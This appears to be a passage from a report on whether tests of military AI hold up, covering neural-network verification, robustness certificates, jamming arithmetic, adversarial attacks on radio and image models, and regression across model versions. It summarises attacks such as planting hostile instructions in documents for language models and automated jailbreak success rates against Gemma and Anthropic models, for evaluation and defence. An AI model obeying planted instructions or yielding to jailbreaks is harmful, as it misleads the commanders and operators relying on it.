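| Sorting small photos into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
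| Classifying photos with VGG-16, a well-known older network | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18, all proved |

VGG-16 was the largest network, and its benchmark dates from 2022. The properties to be proved allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 numbers in the image. If only a few pixels can change, many neurons can't switch on or off, which probably helps explain the perfect score on such a large network. A drone's model with 10 billion parameters would be about 70 times as large as VGG-16, and Fury's planning model more than 700 times as large.

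The gap is much wider for transformers. Those in that benchmark have only two or three layers, with one standard component replaced to make them easier to verify. A 10-billion-parameter model is about 130,000 times as large as the bigger of the benchmark's two transformers. If the size that verification programs could handle doubled every year, closing this gap would take 17 years.

The perfect score on the transformers also needs confirmation. It came from the program ACT, which gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a faulty program that declared everything proved would also score well. They warn that the benchmark may not expose such faults. In a footnote to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues report an earlier case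 in which another program, Marabou, could wrongly rule out counterexamples on the transformer benchmark.

Eight of the 13 programs in 2026 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers want programs to eventually produce proofs that separate software can check. A buyer would need such proofs because a military neural network may be too large for anyone to check the result by hand.

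Rounding can also make a proof fail in practice. Many verification programs assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds numbers at every step. An answer very close to the limit can therefore change with the software or processor. A proof for the laboratory version of a drone's model may not hold for a compressed version on the drone's chip.

### The price of a network that is easy to verify

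Developers can train a network so that programs find its robustness easier to prove, but this usually costs accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for image networks trained in this way. The figures below are for small photos in ten classes, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each proof:

| Largest change per pixel | Network | Right on ordinary images | Right and proved robust | Proof attempts that ran out of time |
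|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps in 255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 steps in 255 | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 steps in 255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 steps in 255 | Wider | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

For changes of up to two steps, the wider network did better on ordinary images, but engineers could prove less about it. The time limit may explain part of the shortfall, since more than twice as many proof attempts ran out of time. To get a guarantee against changes of up to eight steps, the developers had to accept a network that is wrong on more than 40 percent of ordinary images. That error rate is too high for a commander to use the network to identify trucks, even with a proof.

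### Certificates that treat the model as a black box

Randomised smoothing uses only a model's outputs, so it works for a model of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the best-known version in 2019. Testers make many copies of an image and add random noise to every pixel. They run the model on each copy and take the most common answer. If one answer leads by a large enough margin, no small change to the original image can make a different answer the most common.

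The reason is that noise blurs the difference between two similar images. Noisy copies of the original look much like noisy copies of a slightly altered version, so the vote cannot differ much between them. The certified radius, within which the answer cannot change, is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

This R is a distance and not the robustness score. The noise has a standard deviation of σ, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. pA is the lowest plausible probability of the winning answer, and pB the highest plausible probability of any other. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

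R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

Testers measure the distance between two images by squaring the change in each pixel, adding the squares and taking the square root. In a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, moving every pixel by one step in 255 gives a distance of 100/255, or 0.39. A radius of 1.16 would therefore cover the change that ruined the toy truck detector. But with that much noise, the toy detector would recognise even its clearest truck only about 65 percent of the time, so its radius would be only about 0.2. To get a larger radius, developers usually have to train the model on noisy images or remove some of the noise with a second model.

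Testers also need many runs, because they can only estimate pA from a sample. The same arithmetic that applies to a clean test record applies here:

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | pA is at least (95% confidence) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 2,995 | 0.999 | 1.55 |
| 29,956 | 0.9999 | 1.86 |

Running the model a hundred times as often increases the certified radius by only 60 percent. Each certificate also covers just one image. A drone that examined ten images a second, with 299 copies of each, would have to run its model about 3,000 times a second, which is hard to do with a large model on a small computer. The certificate shows that the model's answer is stable, but that answer can still be wrong.

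A painted patch can change an image by far more than the radius covers. A radius of 1.16 covers turning one pixel from black to white, a change of 1, but not turning two, a change of 1.41. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels can produce a change of 10. Researchers have developed other certificates for patches. In one, a model votes on 100 overlapping strips of the image, each four pixels wide. A patch ten pixels wide touches at most 13 strips, so it can't change the result if "truck" leads by more than 26 votes. The guarantee is useful only if the patch stays within the assumed size and the model can recognise a truck from a narrow strip.

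The formula doesn't fit hostile text either, because testers can't add noise to words as they can to the brightness of pixels. Some versions of smoothing delete or replace words at random, and can guarantee that changing a few words won't change the answer. But an opponent who hides instructions in a report can add whole paragraphs. A guarantee that covered added paragraphs would also keep the answer the same when an honest addition should change it, such as a warning that a bridge has collapsed.

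### A certificate for one attack

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PROSAC*, offer a weaker guarantee that is easier to obtain. They certify how often a particular attack succeeds across a whole population of images, without proving anything about a single image. They define risk as the share of images that the model classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. The test has these steps:

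1. Testers choose one attack and fix how much it may change an image.
2. They collect a random sample of images that the developer didn't use for training.
3. They start from the assumption that some setting of the attack, such as its number of search steps, produces a risk above the limit α.
4. They calculate how surprising the results would be if that assumption were true. The most damaging setting decides the outcome.
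5. They call the model safe only if the probability of such good results is at most ζ.

Suppose testers set α at 10 percent and ζ at 5 percent, and use 1,000 images. If the most damaging setting fools the model on 80 of them, a binomial calculation gives a probability of about 2 percent and the model passes. If it fools the model on 90, the probability is about 16 percent and the model fails, although its measured risk of 9 percent is below the 10 percent limit. An attack can have too many settings to try them all, so Feng and colleagues use a search that concentrates on the most damaging ones.

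In tests on image networks of several sizes, larger models were generally more robust than smaller ones, and vision transformers were generally more robust than ResNets, an older design. The result on size agrees with the evidence from vision models that size helps somewhat. But the tests covered particular attacks on images, so they don't show that larger language models are safer.

The certificate doesn't cover an opponent who uses a different attack or makes larger changes. Feng and colleagues accept this limit, and note that nobody could control the risk if the attacker could make changes of any size. Like the calculation for a clean test record, the certificate assumes that the images the model receives in service come from the same source as the sample.

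### Nobody can define a tank

A proof needs a precise statement of what is to be proved, and faster computers wouldn't supply one. The collision-avoidance networks suit formal proof because their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft. Engineers can write down a range for each input and the advice the network must not give within those ranges. For a drone's camera, they would need a definition of a tank in pixels, and if they had one, they could use it to recognise tanks and would hardly need the network. The definition would have to include every model of tank at every angle and distance, in snow and smoke, half hidden by trees or missing a turret, and exclude inflatable decoys.

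Researchers usually start from a photograph with a known label and prove how a network responds to tiny changes in it. One competition benchmark tests whether a network still recognises indoor objects when the camera moves. In its examples, the camera moves by 0.01 millimetres or turns by 0.00025 degrees. A proof for such movements is mathematically valid, but a drone moves much further between frames.

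A more promising approach uses a second network to describe the set of images. In another benchmark, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. Engineers then try to prove that the network being tested estimates the distance correctly for every picture generated from a small range of those five numbers. Such a proof comes closer to a statement about vehicles, but it covers only what the generator can draw. If the generator cannot draw a camouflage net, the proof does not cover vehicles under one.

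For language models, even the condition on the output is hard to write. Engineers can require that an answer contain a valid grid reference, but they have no formula for "the summary leaves out nothing the commander needs" or "the model ignores instructions from the enemy".

### Attempts to certify language models

One competition benchmark does involve a language model, but the proof covers only a small network added after it. The language model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and the small network, which has about 4,000 parameters, uses them to sort the sentence into one of two classes. In one version, the network has to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The designers reworded each sentence, converted the versions into numbers and drew the smallest box around the results. The verification programs then had to prove that the small network gives the right answer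 everywhere in the box, or find a counterexample. The best programs solved all 1,080 problems, finding counterexamples in 662 (61 percent). Some of these may be combinations of numbers that no real sentence produces. An opponent's wording can also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) presents a framework that checks only the ordinary, predictable computations around the language model, using Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Like run-time monitors, the framework leaves the model's own judgement unproved.

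Other researchers are looking for theory that could apply to the model itself. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes matching types of transformer with simpler, well-understood models of computation to predict what each type can and cannot do. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) belongs to work on probabilistic guarantees, which allow for some failures. Neither approach has yet given armed forces a certificate for a leading commercial model.

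The Pentagon's main effort to develop such theory is Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), which DARPA (2024) presented in May 2024. The programme tests whether mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee when a model will or won't have a capability. In its solicitation, DARPA stated that methods for guaranteeing what AI systems can do "do not currently exist". In *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, DARPA objects to testing models with quizzes, because a model that answers one question correctly may fail a reworded version.

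One group of contractors develops the theory and another evaluates it at scale, according to NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*. Kitware has a $3.7 million contract to lead the evaluation, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The programme's manager, Patrick Shafto, was due to review its first year in a 2026 keynote. In his abstract for the talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, he writes that there is still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". The abstract lists no results, and DARPA doesn't appear to have published a guarantee for any large model.

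### What would change the verdict

Proof would reach the models on Fury's vehicles if a program could prove within hours that, for most images in a military test set, no change of one step per pixel alters the answer of an ordinary 10-billion-parameter transformer. Separate software would also have to be able to check the proof. Faster programs may help. Researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to write Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months, and it solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error. But faster programming doesn't remove the exponential number of cases, so developers may also have to design large models for verification from the start, without the loss of accuracy seen in today's small models designed this way.

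Such a proof would still cover only faint changes. For a proof to apply to combat, engineers would need a generator that can simulate what an opponent can do to a truck, including nets, paint, smoke and decoys. They would then have to test the generator against real photographs and attempts at deception. This is a large task, but they could reuse the generator for every new model, whereas red teams now have to start again with each one.

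AIQ could change the conclusion about language models without proving anything about every possible prompt. Its researchers could publish forecasts of failure rates, as red teams could for their own results, and then let independent testers reword the questions and change the documents. If the forecasts held for several models and tasks, commanders would have a theory that predicts performance beyond the test set. They would still need a separate guarantee against an opponent who searches for inputs that make the model fail.

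## Whether test results hold under jamming and in combat

A forecast or a proof about a model's behaviour assumes certain inputs. When an opponent jams the sensors or the radio link, the model receives less, older or false data, and its test score may no longer apply. The drop in performance depends first on the strength of the jamming at the receiving antenna, which engineers can calculate.

### The jamming-to-signal ratio

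A transmitter's energy spreads out as it travels, so in free space a receiver twice as far away picks up a quarter of the power. The jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) compares what a receiver picks up from the jammer with what it picks up from the friendly transmitter:

J/S = (Pj / Ps) × (ds / dj)²

Pj and Ps are the powers of the jammer and the friendly transmitter, and dj and ds are their distances from the receiver. The formula assumes that both use the same frequency and equal antennas, and that nothing blocks either signal.

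If an operator sends commands with 1 watt to a drone 10 kilometres away, and a 10-watt jammer is 5 kilometres from the drone, the ratio of jamming power to signal power at the drone is 10 × 2², or 40 to 1. Engineers usually give this ratio in decibels (dB), ten times its base-10 logarithm, so 40 to 1 is about 16 dB.

If the radio hops among 100 channels and the jammer has to cover them all, each channel receives only a hundredth of the jamming power. The ratio of jamming to signal falls to 0.4, or −4 dB. Short commands may still get through at that ratio, but video may not, because it needs far more data per second.

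The ratio also changes during a flight. Suppose the jammer protects a target 15 kilometres from the operator, and the drone flies straight towards it:

| Distance flown | Distance to the jammer | J/S | In decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 13 km | 0.24 | −6 dB |
| 5 km | 10 km | 2.5 | 4 dB |
| 10 km | 5 km | 40 | 16 dB |
| 14 km | 1 km | 1,960 | 33 dB |

The drone's radio link is worst near the target, where the drone most needs a large remote model or a human supervisor. A commander therefore learns little from a test report that gives only the jammer's power. Testers have to measure the ratio of the jamming signal to the link's signal at the drone, because hills and buildings can block either one. The Atlantic Council considers dominance of the radio spectrum a condition for winning a war fought with AI.

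### From a weak link to a wrong answer

Suppose a drone sends each video frame in 20 packets, and jamming destroys one packet in ten at random. Only 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent, of the frames arrive complete. A model trained on complete frames may miss a truck in the damaged ones, or report one that isn't there. The radio can send the lost packets again, but this takes time, so the model gets complete but outdated data. If a truck moves at 10 metres a second and its position arrives 30 seconds late, it is 300 metres from where the planning model places it. A false navigation signal can cause an error of the same size without any delay.

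When the link fails completely, a system like Fury has to rely on the smaller models on board. Suppose the large model recognises 95 percent of trucks, the small one recognises 80 percent, and the link works 30 percent of the time. The system as a whole then recognises

0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 80 = 84.5 percent

This average applies only if jamming comes at random moments. If the small model recognises only half of all trucks in smoke, the opponent can wait for smoke before jamming, and the relevant figure is then 50 percent.

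### Noise and shaped signals

A noise jammer needs to know only the signal's frequency. Testers measure its effect by raising the ratio of jamming power to signal power (J/S) in steps and recording how many packets are lost and how many answers the model gets right at each step.

An opponent can also transmit a signal shaped to mislead a particular classifier. This mainly threatens models that interpret radio signals themselves, for example to recognise a radar or a drone's control link. The signal can be weak, and the link may go on working normally, so the operator has no warning. Testers measure its strength by the perturbation-to-signal ratio:

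PSR = 10 × log₁₀(‖δ‖² / ‖x‖²)

Here ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in the original signal, and ‖δ‖² is the same sum for the disturbance. At −20 dB, the disturbance has one hundredth of the signal's energy. Testers report an attack success rate for each value of the ratio. They should also say whether they counted any wrong answer as a success or only one that the attacker had chosen.

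The noise jammer in the example used 10 watts to reach +16 dB relative to the signal. A shaped signal at −20 dB is 36 dB weaker, so the jammer would need about 4,000 times less power, or 2.5 milliwatts, if the shaped signal could reach the model exactly as its designer intended. But radio waves reflect off objects and fade on the way, and the receiver filters what arrives. The central question about shaped signals is how much of their effect remains after these changes.

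### What the radio experiments found

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, studied this question with models that use Wi-Fi to observe people. A receiver measures how a moving body changes the Wi-Fi signal, and a model uses these measurements to work out what the person is doing or who it is. The researchers tested five model designs on four datasets, two from a laboratory and two from homes and offices.

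The attacker knew the model completely. In the unconstrained version of the attack, any number in the data could change independently. In the constrained version, the disturbance had to behave more like a real radio signal. It had to vary smoothly over time and between neighbouring frequencies, and affect the receiver's antennas in a related way. The average success rates were:

| Task | Data from | Unconstrained | Constrained |
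|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an activity | Laboratory | 53.5% | 27.1% |
| Recognising an activity | Homes and offices | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| Identifying a person | Laboratory | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| Identifying a person | Homes and offices | 2.2% | 5.4% |

The constraints cut the attacks' success rate by half or more when the model was recognizing activities, but made no consistent difference when it was identifying people. These averages cover all five designs and disturbances from −40 to −5 dB, and individual results vary widely. An attack on activity recognition succeeded if it caused any wrong answer, but an attack on identification had to make the model name a particular other person. That is harder on any task, and may partly explain why identification looks much harder to attack.

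An attacker in the field would rarely have the model or the time to compute a new disturbance for every moment. Disturbances designed on one model and used against another succeeded at most 22 percent of the time, on data from activities in homes and offices at −5 dB. A single disturbance reused on every input is more practical for a jammer. On the same data at −10 dB, it succeeded 72.3 percent of the time without constraints and 20.5 percent with them.

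Larger models were not steadily more robust. The most resistant design on average was a multilayer perceptron, a plain network without special parts for time or space. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes call it simple, but it had the most parameters, from 11 to 96 million depending on the dataset. On laboratory activities, attackers fooled it 4 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the smallest network, 58 percent for a network with 11 million parameters, and 61 percent for a transformer with 8 million or fewer. The designs differ in too many ways for these results to isolate the effect of size.

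Training against attacks helped, but accuracy remained low. At −10 dB, models with adversarial training correctly identified 36 percent of activities in laboratories and 9 percent of those in homes and offices. With randomised smoothing, the figures were 29 and 23 percent.

In these tests, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes inserted all the disturbances into the data after the receiver had measured the signal, rather than transmitting the disturbances. They treat the unconstrained results as an upper limit on what a transmitter could achieve and the constrained results as an approximation of it. They have not yet checked that approximation against real attacks.

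A drone can also use a model to recognise the kind of jamming it faces, so that it can choose a countermeasure. In *Jamming Identification with Differential Transformer for Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish suppression jamming, which drowns the signal, from "dexterous" jamming, which disrupts one function of the receiver, such as synchronisation. Their model turns the received signal into a picture of its frequencies over time and classifies the jamming as one of eight types. An opponent could make the model choose the wrong type by adding a small disturbance designed to mislead it, and the drone might then use the wrong countermeasure.

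The researchers protect the model in two main ways. First, the model calculates two sets of attention weights and subtracts 0.8 times the second from the first, to remove attention to irrelevant parts of the picture. For example, if the two weights are 0.5 and 0.2 for the important part and 0.3 and 0.3 for an irrelevant part, the results are 0.34 and 0.06. Second, several branches of the model each receive the picture with different random parts hidden, and the model combines their outputs, so a disturbance has to cause errors in more than one branch.

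In simulations, this model resisted disturbances better than earlier methods, even though the attacker knew its parameters. But the attack was limited only in size and had none of the physical constraints that mattered so much in the Wi-Fi study. The model can also only identify eight types of jamming, so it would mislabel any other type as one of those eight.

Tests that combine a jammed link with a large model are rare. In one, *面向大语言模型协作感知的海域通信抗干扰* (刘, 肖 and colleagues, 2026) simulates vessels at sea sending images, video and other data over a jammed link to models such as LLaVA, which interprets pictures and text. The simulated jammer learns from experience which transmissions to attack. The proposed system responds by choosing the transmission power, the channel and the model together. It improved perception accuracy by 13.6 percent over a comparison system and reduced delay by 21.7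 percent. This shows that a better link can make the same kind of model more useful, although only in simulation and against one kind of jammer.

None of these experiments tests attacks on a radio-signal foundation model with billions of parameters, and very few such tests have been published. The largest network in the Wi-Fi study is about a hundredth the size of the 10-billion-parameter models on Fury's vehicles. A military buyer would have to commission attack tests on large radio models.

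### A Chinese command aid under simulated jamming

In April 2026, news outlets in several countries reported that a Chinese language-model system had beaten experienced officers in a simulated landing and kept working under heavy jamming. The claims come from a paper led by Bo Huang of China's National University of Defence Technology, published on 12 March in the journal *Command Control and Simulation*, according to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026). The system combines a language model with live battlefield data and tells a battalion's commander which important facts are still missing.

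In one episode, the AI detected an enemy armoured battalion on the move and flagged that the location of the enemy's reserves was unknown, which could mean an ambush. La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026) reports that it then assigned reconnaissance units to find them. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani* and the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber report that it only recommended this, which an officer could have rejected.

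The widely reported figure of 43 percent is ambiguous. DonanımHaber reports that the system shortened the cycle of observing, deciding and acting by 43 percent, so a decision that took 100 minutes would take 57. CW Pakistan reports that the command team acted 43 percent faster, which would mean about 70 minutes.

The second is the score of over 90 percent under jamming. Most accounts describe it as accuracy in recalling vital data, but La República calls it precision. These are different measures:

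recall = important facts found / all important facts

precision = important facts found / all facts reported

If a scenario contains 20 important facts and the system reports 40 facts, 18 of them important, its recall is 90 percent but its precision is only 45 percent. The commander then has to sort through 22 unimportant facts during a landing.

The effect of the jamming is also unclear, because CW Pakistan gives neither its strength nor the share of reports it blocked. Jamming can stop a report from arriving, but it can't erase one already in the computer's memory. If the system had to recall only reports it had received, an ordinary database would score 100 percent, however strong the jamming. If jamming blocked half of all reports and the system recalled 90 percent of the rest, it would have only 45 percent of what the commander needed.

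The comparison group was five military experts with an average of 12 years' service. If the system were no better than they were, it would still have a one in six chance of beating all five, so such a result could easily be luck. Adding more experts would make luck a less likely explanation, but if they all faced the same landing, the test still wouldn't show how the system would do in another scenario.

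The developers acknowledge two limits, according to DonanımHaber. The system has little information to use when a commander is new and has no record of past decisions. It is also trained only for coastal operations and hasn't been thoroughly tested in cities or mountains.

The team that built the system also tested it, and the press reports are not independent confirmation. Digi24 credits the *South China Morning Post*. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argues that in January 2024 the newspaper completely misrepresented an earlier paper in this journal, and that the paper contained no military AI. Baidu's shares fell 11.5 percent after that story. The newer report may well be accurate, but the test is best treated as a developer's demonstration until someone outside the university repeats it and fully describes the jamming.

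### Maven, drone boats and Ukraine

The Maven figures from 2024, 60 percent for the software and 84 percent for human analysts, come from an Army corps that used the system, so they are closer to combat than any laboratory score. Bloomberg, which reported them that February, added that Maven's figure could fall below 30 percent in snow, even without interference from an opponent.

A single average doesn't show how much a model's accuracy depends on the weather. If Maven recognised 65 percent of objects in clear conditions and 30 percent in snow, it would average 60 percent when one image in seven showed snow. In a winter campaign with snow in half the images, the same model would average 47.5 percent. Jamming that damages video lowers the average in the same way, except that the opponent decides how many images it affects. The Army doesn't appear to have published a newer comparison or a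 score for damaged video.

Many systems fail in the field for reasons unrelated to recognition. In May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software stopped during a US Navy exercise off California. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that November that the boats had rejected their commands and gone into idle as a built-in precaution. On this account, the command software failed without any opponent deceiving a model, so better scores on images of ships would not have prevented the failure. The precaution worked as designed but left the boats drifting, which would have made them easy targets in combat.

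Engineers can tell such failures apart if the vehicle records both what its sensors measured and what reached the model. They then run the model again on the recordings:

| Result of the replay | Likely source of the failure |
|---|---|
| The model is wrong even on the sensors' original data | The model, or something deceptive in the scene |
| The model is right on the original data but wrong on what it received | The link |
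| The model is right on what it received, but the vehicle still failed | Navigation, control software or a mechanical part |

The war in Ukraine has produced the most experience with AI-guided drones under jamming, but few public records of it. On many of these drones, a pilot chooses the target and onboard software steers for the last stretch, so the drone no longer needs the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. That would reduce the number of drones needed per hit from about seven to one or two.

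An improvement that large doesn't require a very good model. Suppose a pilot hits the target 75 percent of the time when the link holds, but jamming breaks the link in four flights out of five. Pilots then succeed in 15 percent of flights. Software that steers as well as the pilot but needs no link on the final approach succeeds in 75 percent, and the whole gain comes from not needing the link. Bondar's estimate is therefore good evidence that on-board guidance helps against jamming, but it is little evidence of whether the software could choose the right target by itself or ignore a decoy.

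Other reports from Ukraine are less favourable. The same *Wall Street Journal* investigation reported that soldiers of Ukraine's security service had stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because the drones crashed and missed their targets. A crash could result from jamming, a faulty part or bad guidance. Without recordings from the drone, even a witness may not be able to tell which.

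### Whether laboratory attacks are practical

Some researchers doubt that opponents will bother to attack the models. In a 2022 report for the research organisation RAND, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic papers suggest. They imagine US forces searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and receivers that pick up its radio signals. AI examines the data from all three, and people check what it finds.

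Their own laboratory results could seem to support the opposite view. They trained a small network to sort pictures and attacked it with different amounts of information:

| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no attack) | 73% |
| Neither the training data nor the design | 18% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
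| The complete model | 8% |

Secrecy helped the defender very little, because even the least informed attacker reduced accuracy to 18 percent. When the researchers blurred that attacker's training pictures, to imitate an opponent with different cameras, accuracy under attack rose only to 20 percent.

But these attacks changed the images inside the computer. Zhang and colleagues point out that an opponent who can do that has already broken into the network and could do more serious damage. An opponent without such access has to change the object itself or the signals it gives off, which is harder. Camouflage and concealment are often cheaper and more effective, and they require no knowledge of the model.

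This argument is persuasive for a truck under a net, but it is narrow. The report covers only hiding objects and leaves decoys that cause false alarms for later work. It also predates the military use of language models, for which planting a document is an easy attack that needs no access to the network. The National Academies committee takes physical attacks on Air Force systems more seriously than the report does, and wants red teams to look for them so that developers can train their models against what the teams find.

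Zhang and colleagues expect a combination of sensors to reduce the risk further. Suppose an opponent can hide a truck from the camera with a probability of 60 percent, and from the radar and the radio receivers with a probability of 30 percent each. If these are independent, the truck escapes all three with a probability of

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 5.4 percent

Jamming undermines this protection and can make a patch that seemed impractical against three sensors worth using. If the opponent jams the radar completely, the probability rises to 18 percent. If the truck's crew also keeps radio silence, the receivers have nothing to detect, only the camera is left, and the probability rises to 60 percent.

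They also draw a lesson from the Second World War, when each side kept defeating the other's radars and radios, and the advantage went to whoever noticed a failure first and replaced the equipment fastest. For AI, they estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and installing new software takes hours. They can't give a typical time for noticing an attack, because that depends on luck and on how often somebody checks.

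### Telling an attack from a malfunction

Attacks are hard to notice because models also fail without being attacked. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study commissioned by the British Foreign Office, examined how attacks on military AI could affect relations between states. It found that deliberate attacks are hard to distinguish from ordinary malfunctions and hard to attribute, which can lead to miscalculation and mistrust.

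Suppose a drone's recognition model fails for ordinary reasons on five missions in 100, and an opponent attacks one mission in 100 and always succeeds. When the model fails, the probability that an attack caused it is only about one in six. Blaming the enemy for every failure would therefore usually be wrong, but a commander who never did so would miss every attack.

A series of failures is more informative than a single one, but it doesn't prove an attack. If ten drones fly over the same town each day and each has an independent 5 percent chance of failing, four or more will fail on about one day in 1,000. Four failures in a day therefore suggest a shared cause, but that could be fog as well as an attack, so the commander also needs to know about the weather. Replaying the recordings can rule out the link and the vehicle as causes. If the model is wrong on the original picture, though, engineers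 still have to decide whether an odd pattern on a roof was painted there to fool the model or is an ordinary part of the roof.

RAND also warns that armed forces often use the same communications for conventional and nuclear forces. An opponent who attacks AI in a conventional command system could accidentally disrupt nuclear command, and the side under attack might mistake the disruption for a deliberate first step. RAND recommends reviews after serious incidents, more information sharing between allies, and channels for rivals to clear up misunderstandings.

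The study uses five scenarios, so it can explain how a misjudgement could happen but not how often it would. It is compatible with the view that most laboratory attacks are impractical, because even a rare attack can do harm if commanders begin to suspect one behind every malfunction. RAND Europe found that merely being seen as vulnerable can weaken the credibility of a country's defence.

### A test that would settle the matter

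A direct comparison could measure how much of a laboratory result holds up in the field, which is the point in dispute. Testers would use laboratory work to predict how often one version of a drone and its models would find the right truck under four conditions: no interference, jamming, a painted pattern, and both together. After they published the predictions, an independent team would fly the missions over varied terrain against an opposing unit that placed its own jammers and painted its own trucks. SABER comes close to this for small models but leaves out large generative ones, and the Pentagon's planned test software only simulates a degraded network.

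The main obstacle is the number of flights. Testers need about 400, divided equally among the four conditions, to detect that jamming or paint lowers success from 90 to 80 percent. They need about four times as many, or 1,600, to detect that the combination lowers success by 10 points more than the sum of the two separate effects. They can avoid most of these flights by recording the sensor data and radio signals on a few hundred and replaying them to the models in different combinations. The remaining flights would check whether the replays predict what happens in the air.

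During these flights, testers would record J/S at the drone, the share of data that arrived, how old it was, the position error and which model was in control. They would keep one set of results for jamming on a random schedule, which gives a fair average, and another for jamming timed by the opposing unit, which shows how much worse a thinking opponent can make the results.

If painted patterns and shaped signals regularly lost most of their effect in the field, Zhang and colleagues would be right, and armed forces could focus more on ordinary jamming and camouflage. If models performed much worse under the combined condition than predicted, separate laboratory tests would not be a safe basis for fielding a model. If the predictions held for several different drones, testers could replace much of the flying with laboratory work.

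Combat data could answer part of the question sooner if a force collected them carefully. A unit may save its AI-guided drones for the most heavily jammed targets, or for the easiest ones, and either choice distorts a comparison with ordinary drones. A Ukrainian brigade with two kinds of guidance for the same drone could randomly choose which kind flies each mission, and record the jamming and the outcome. A few hundred missions would show how much AI guidance helps against an opponent who is trying to stop it.

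## Whether the fielded model is still the tested one

Results from a few hundred recorded missions would apply only to the model used in them. By the time analysts publish those results, the supplier may have replaced the model, or engineers may have compressed it to fit a smaller computer. An agent's memory may also have accumulated material that the testers never saw. Even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently on different days.

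### New versions of the same model

Suppliers usually release a new version because it scores higher on average. It may still get some things wrong that the old version got right, which Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call negative flips. In one of their examples, a Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey. A change in average accuracy is the difference between two shares:

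change in accuracy = share newly right − share newly wrong

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, gave successive versions of several models the same instructions. Each model judged how relevant a passage of text was to a search query, much as a headquarters might sort reports, and the researchers compared its grades with those of people. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, 21.8 percent of the judgements became right and 6.7 percent became wrong, for a net gain of about 15 points. Other updates went differently:

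| Update | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 23% | 38% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 48% | 49% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 58% | 37% | 28.0% |

Accuracy here is the average over two test collections. The figures in the last column must be shares of all judgements, not of the older version's correct judgements, as Yu and colleagues describe them. A loss of 28 percent of the older version's 58 percent would be only 16 points, but accuracy fell by 21. GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong nearly half of the judgements its predecessor had got right. With a second, more structured set of instructions its accuracy rose, so the new model wasn't simply worse. A staff that has refined its instructions for one model has to test them again with the next.

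Google released Gemini Flash 3.5 to 3.8 within three and a half months in 2026. With updates this frequent, a buyer needs a quick way to find answers that flip from one version to the next. Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign of these flips, such as low confidence in the new answer, across five updates of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. No single sign worked for every task and update.

Resistance to attack can also get worse. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran the same automated search for attacks against four generations of Google's Gemma models. From oldest to newest, the success rates were 21.3, 19.0, 33.7 and 12.3 percent. With three runs per model the differences aren't statistically significant, although every run against the third generation succeeded more often than any run against the second or fourth.

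*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 harmful requests and two kinds of automated attack. Attacks succeeded 5.76 percent of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent against Fable 5 and 8.19 percent against the newer Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase.

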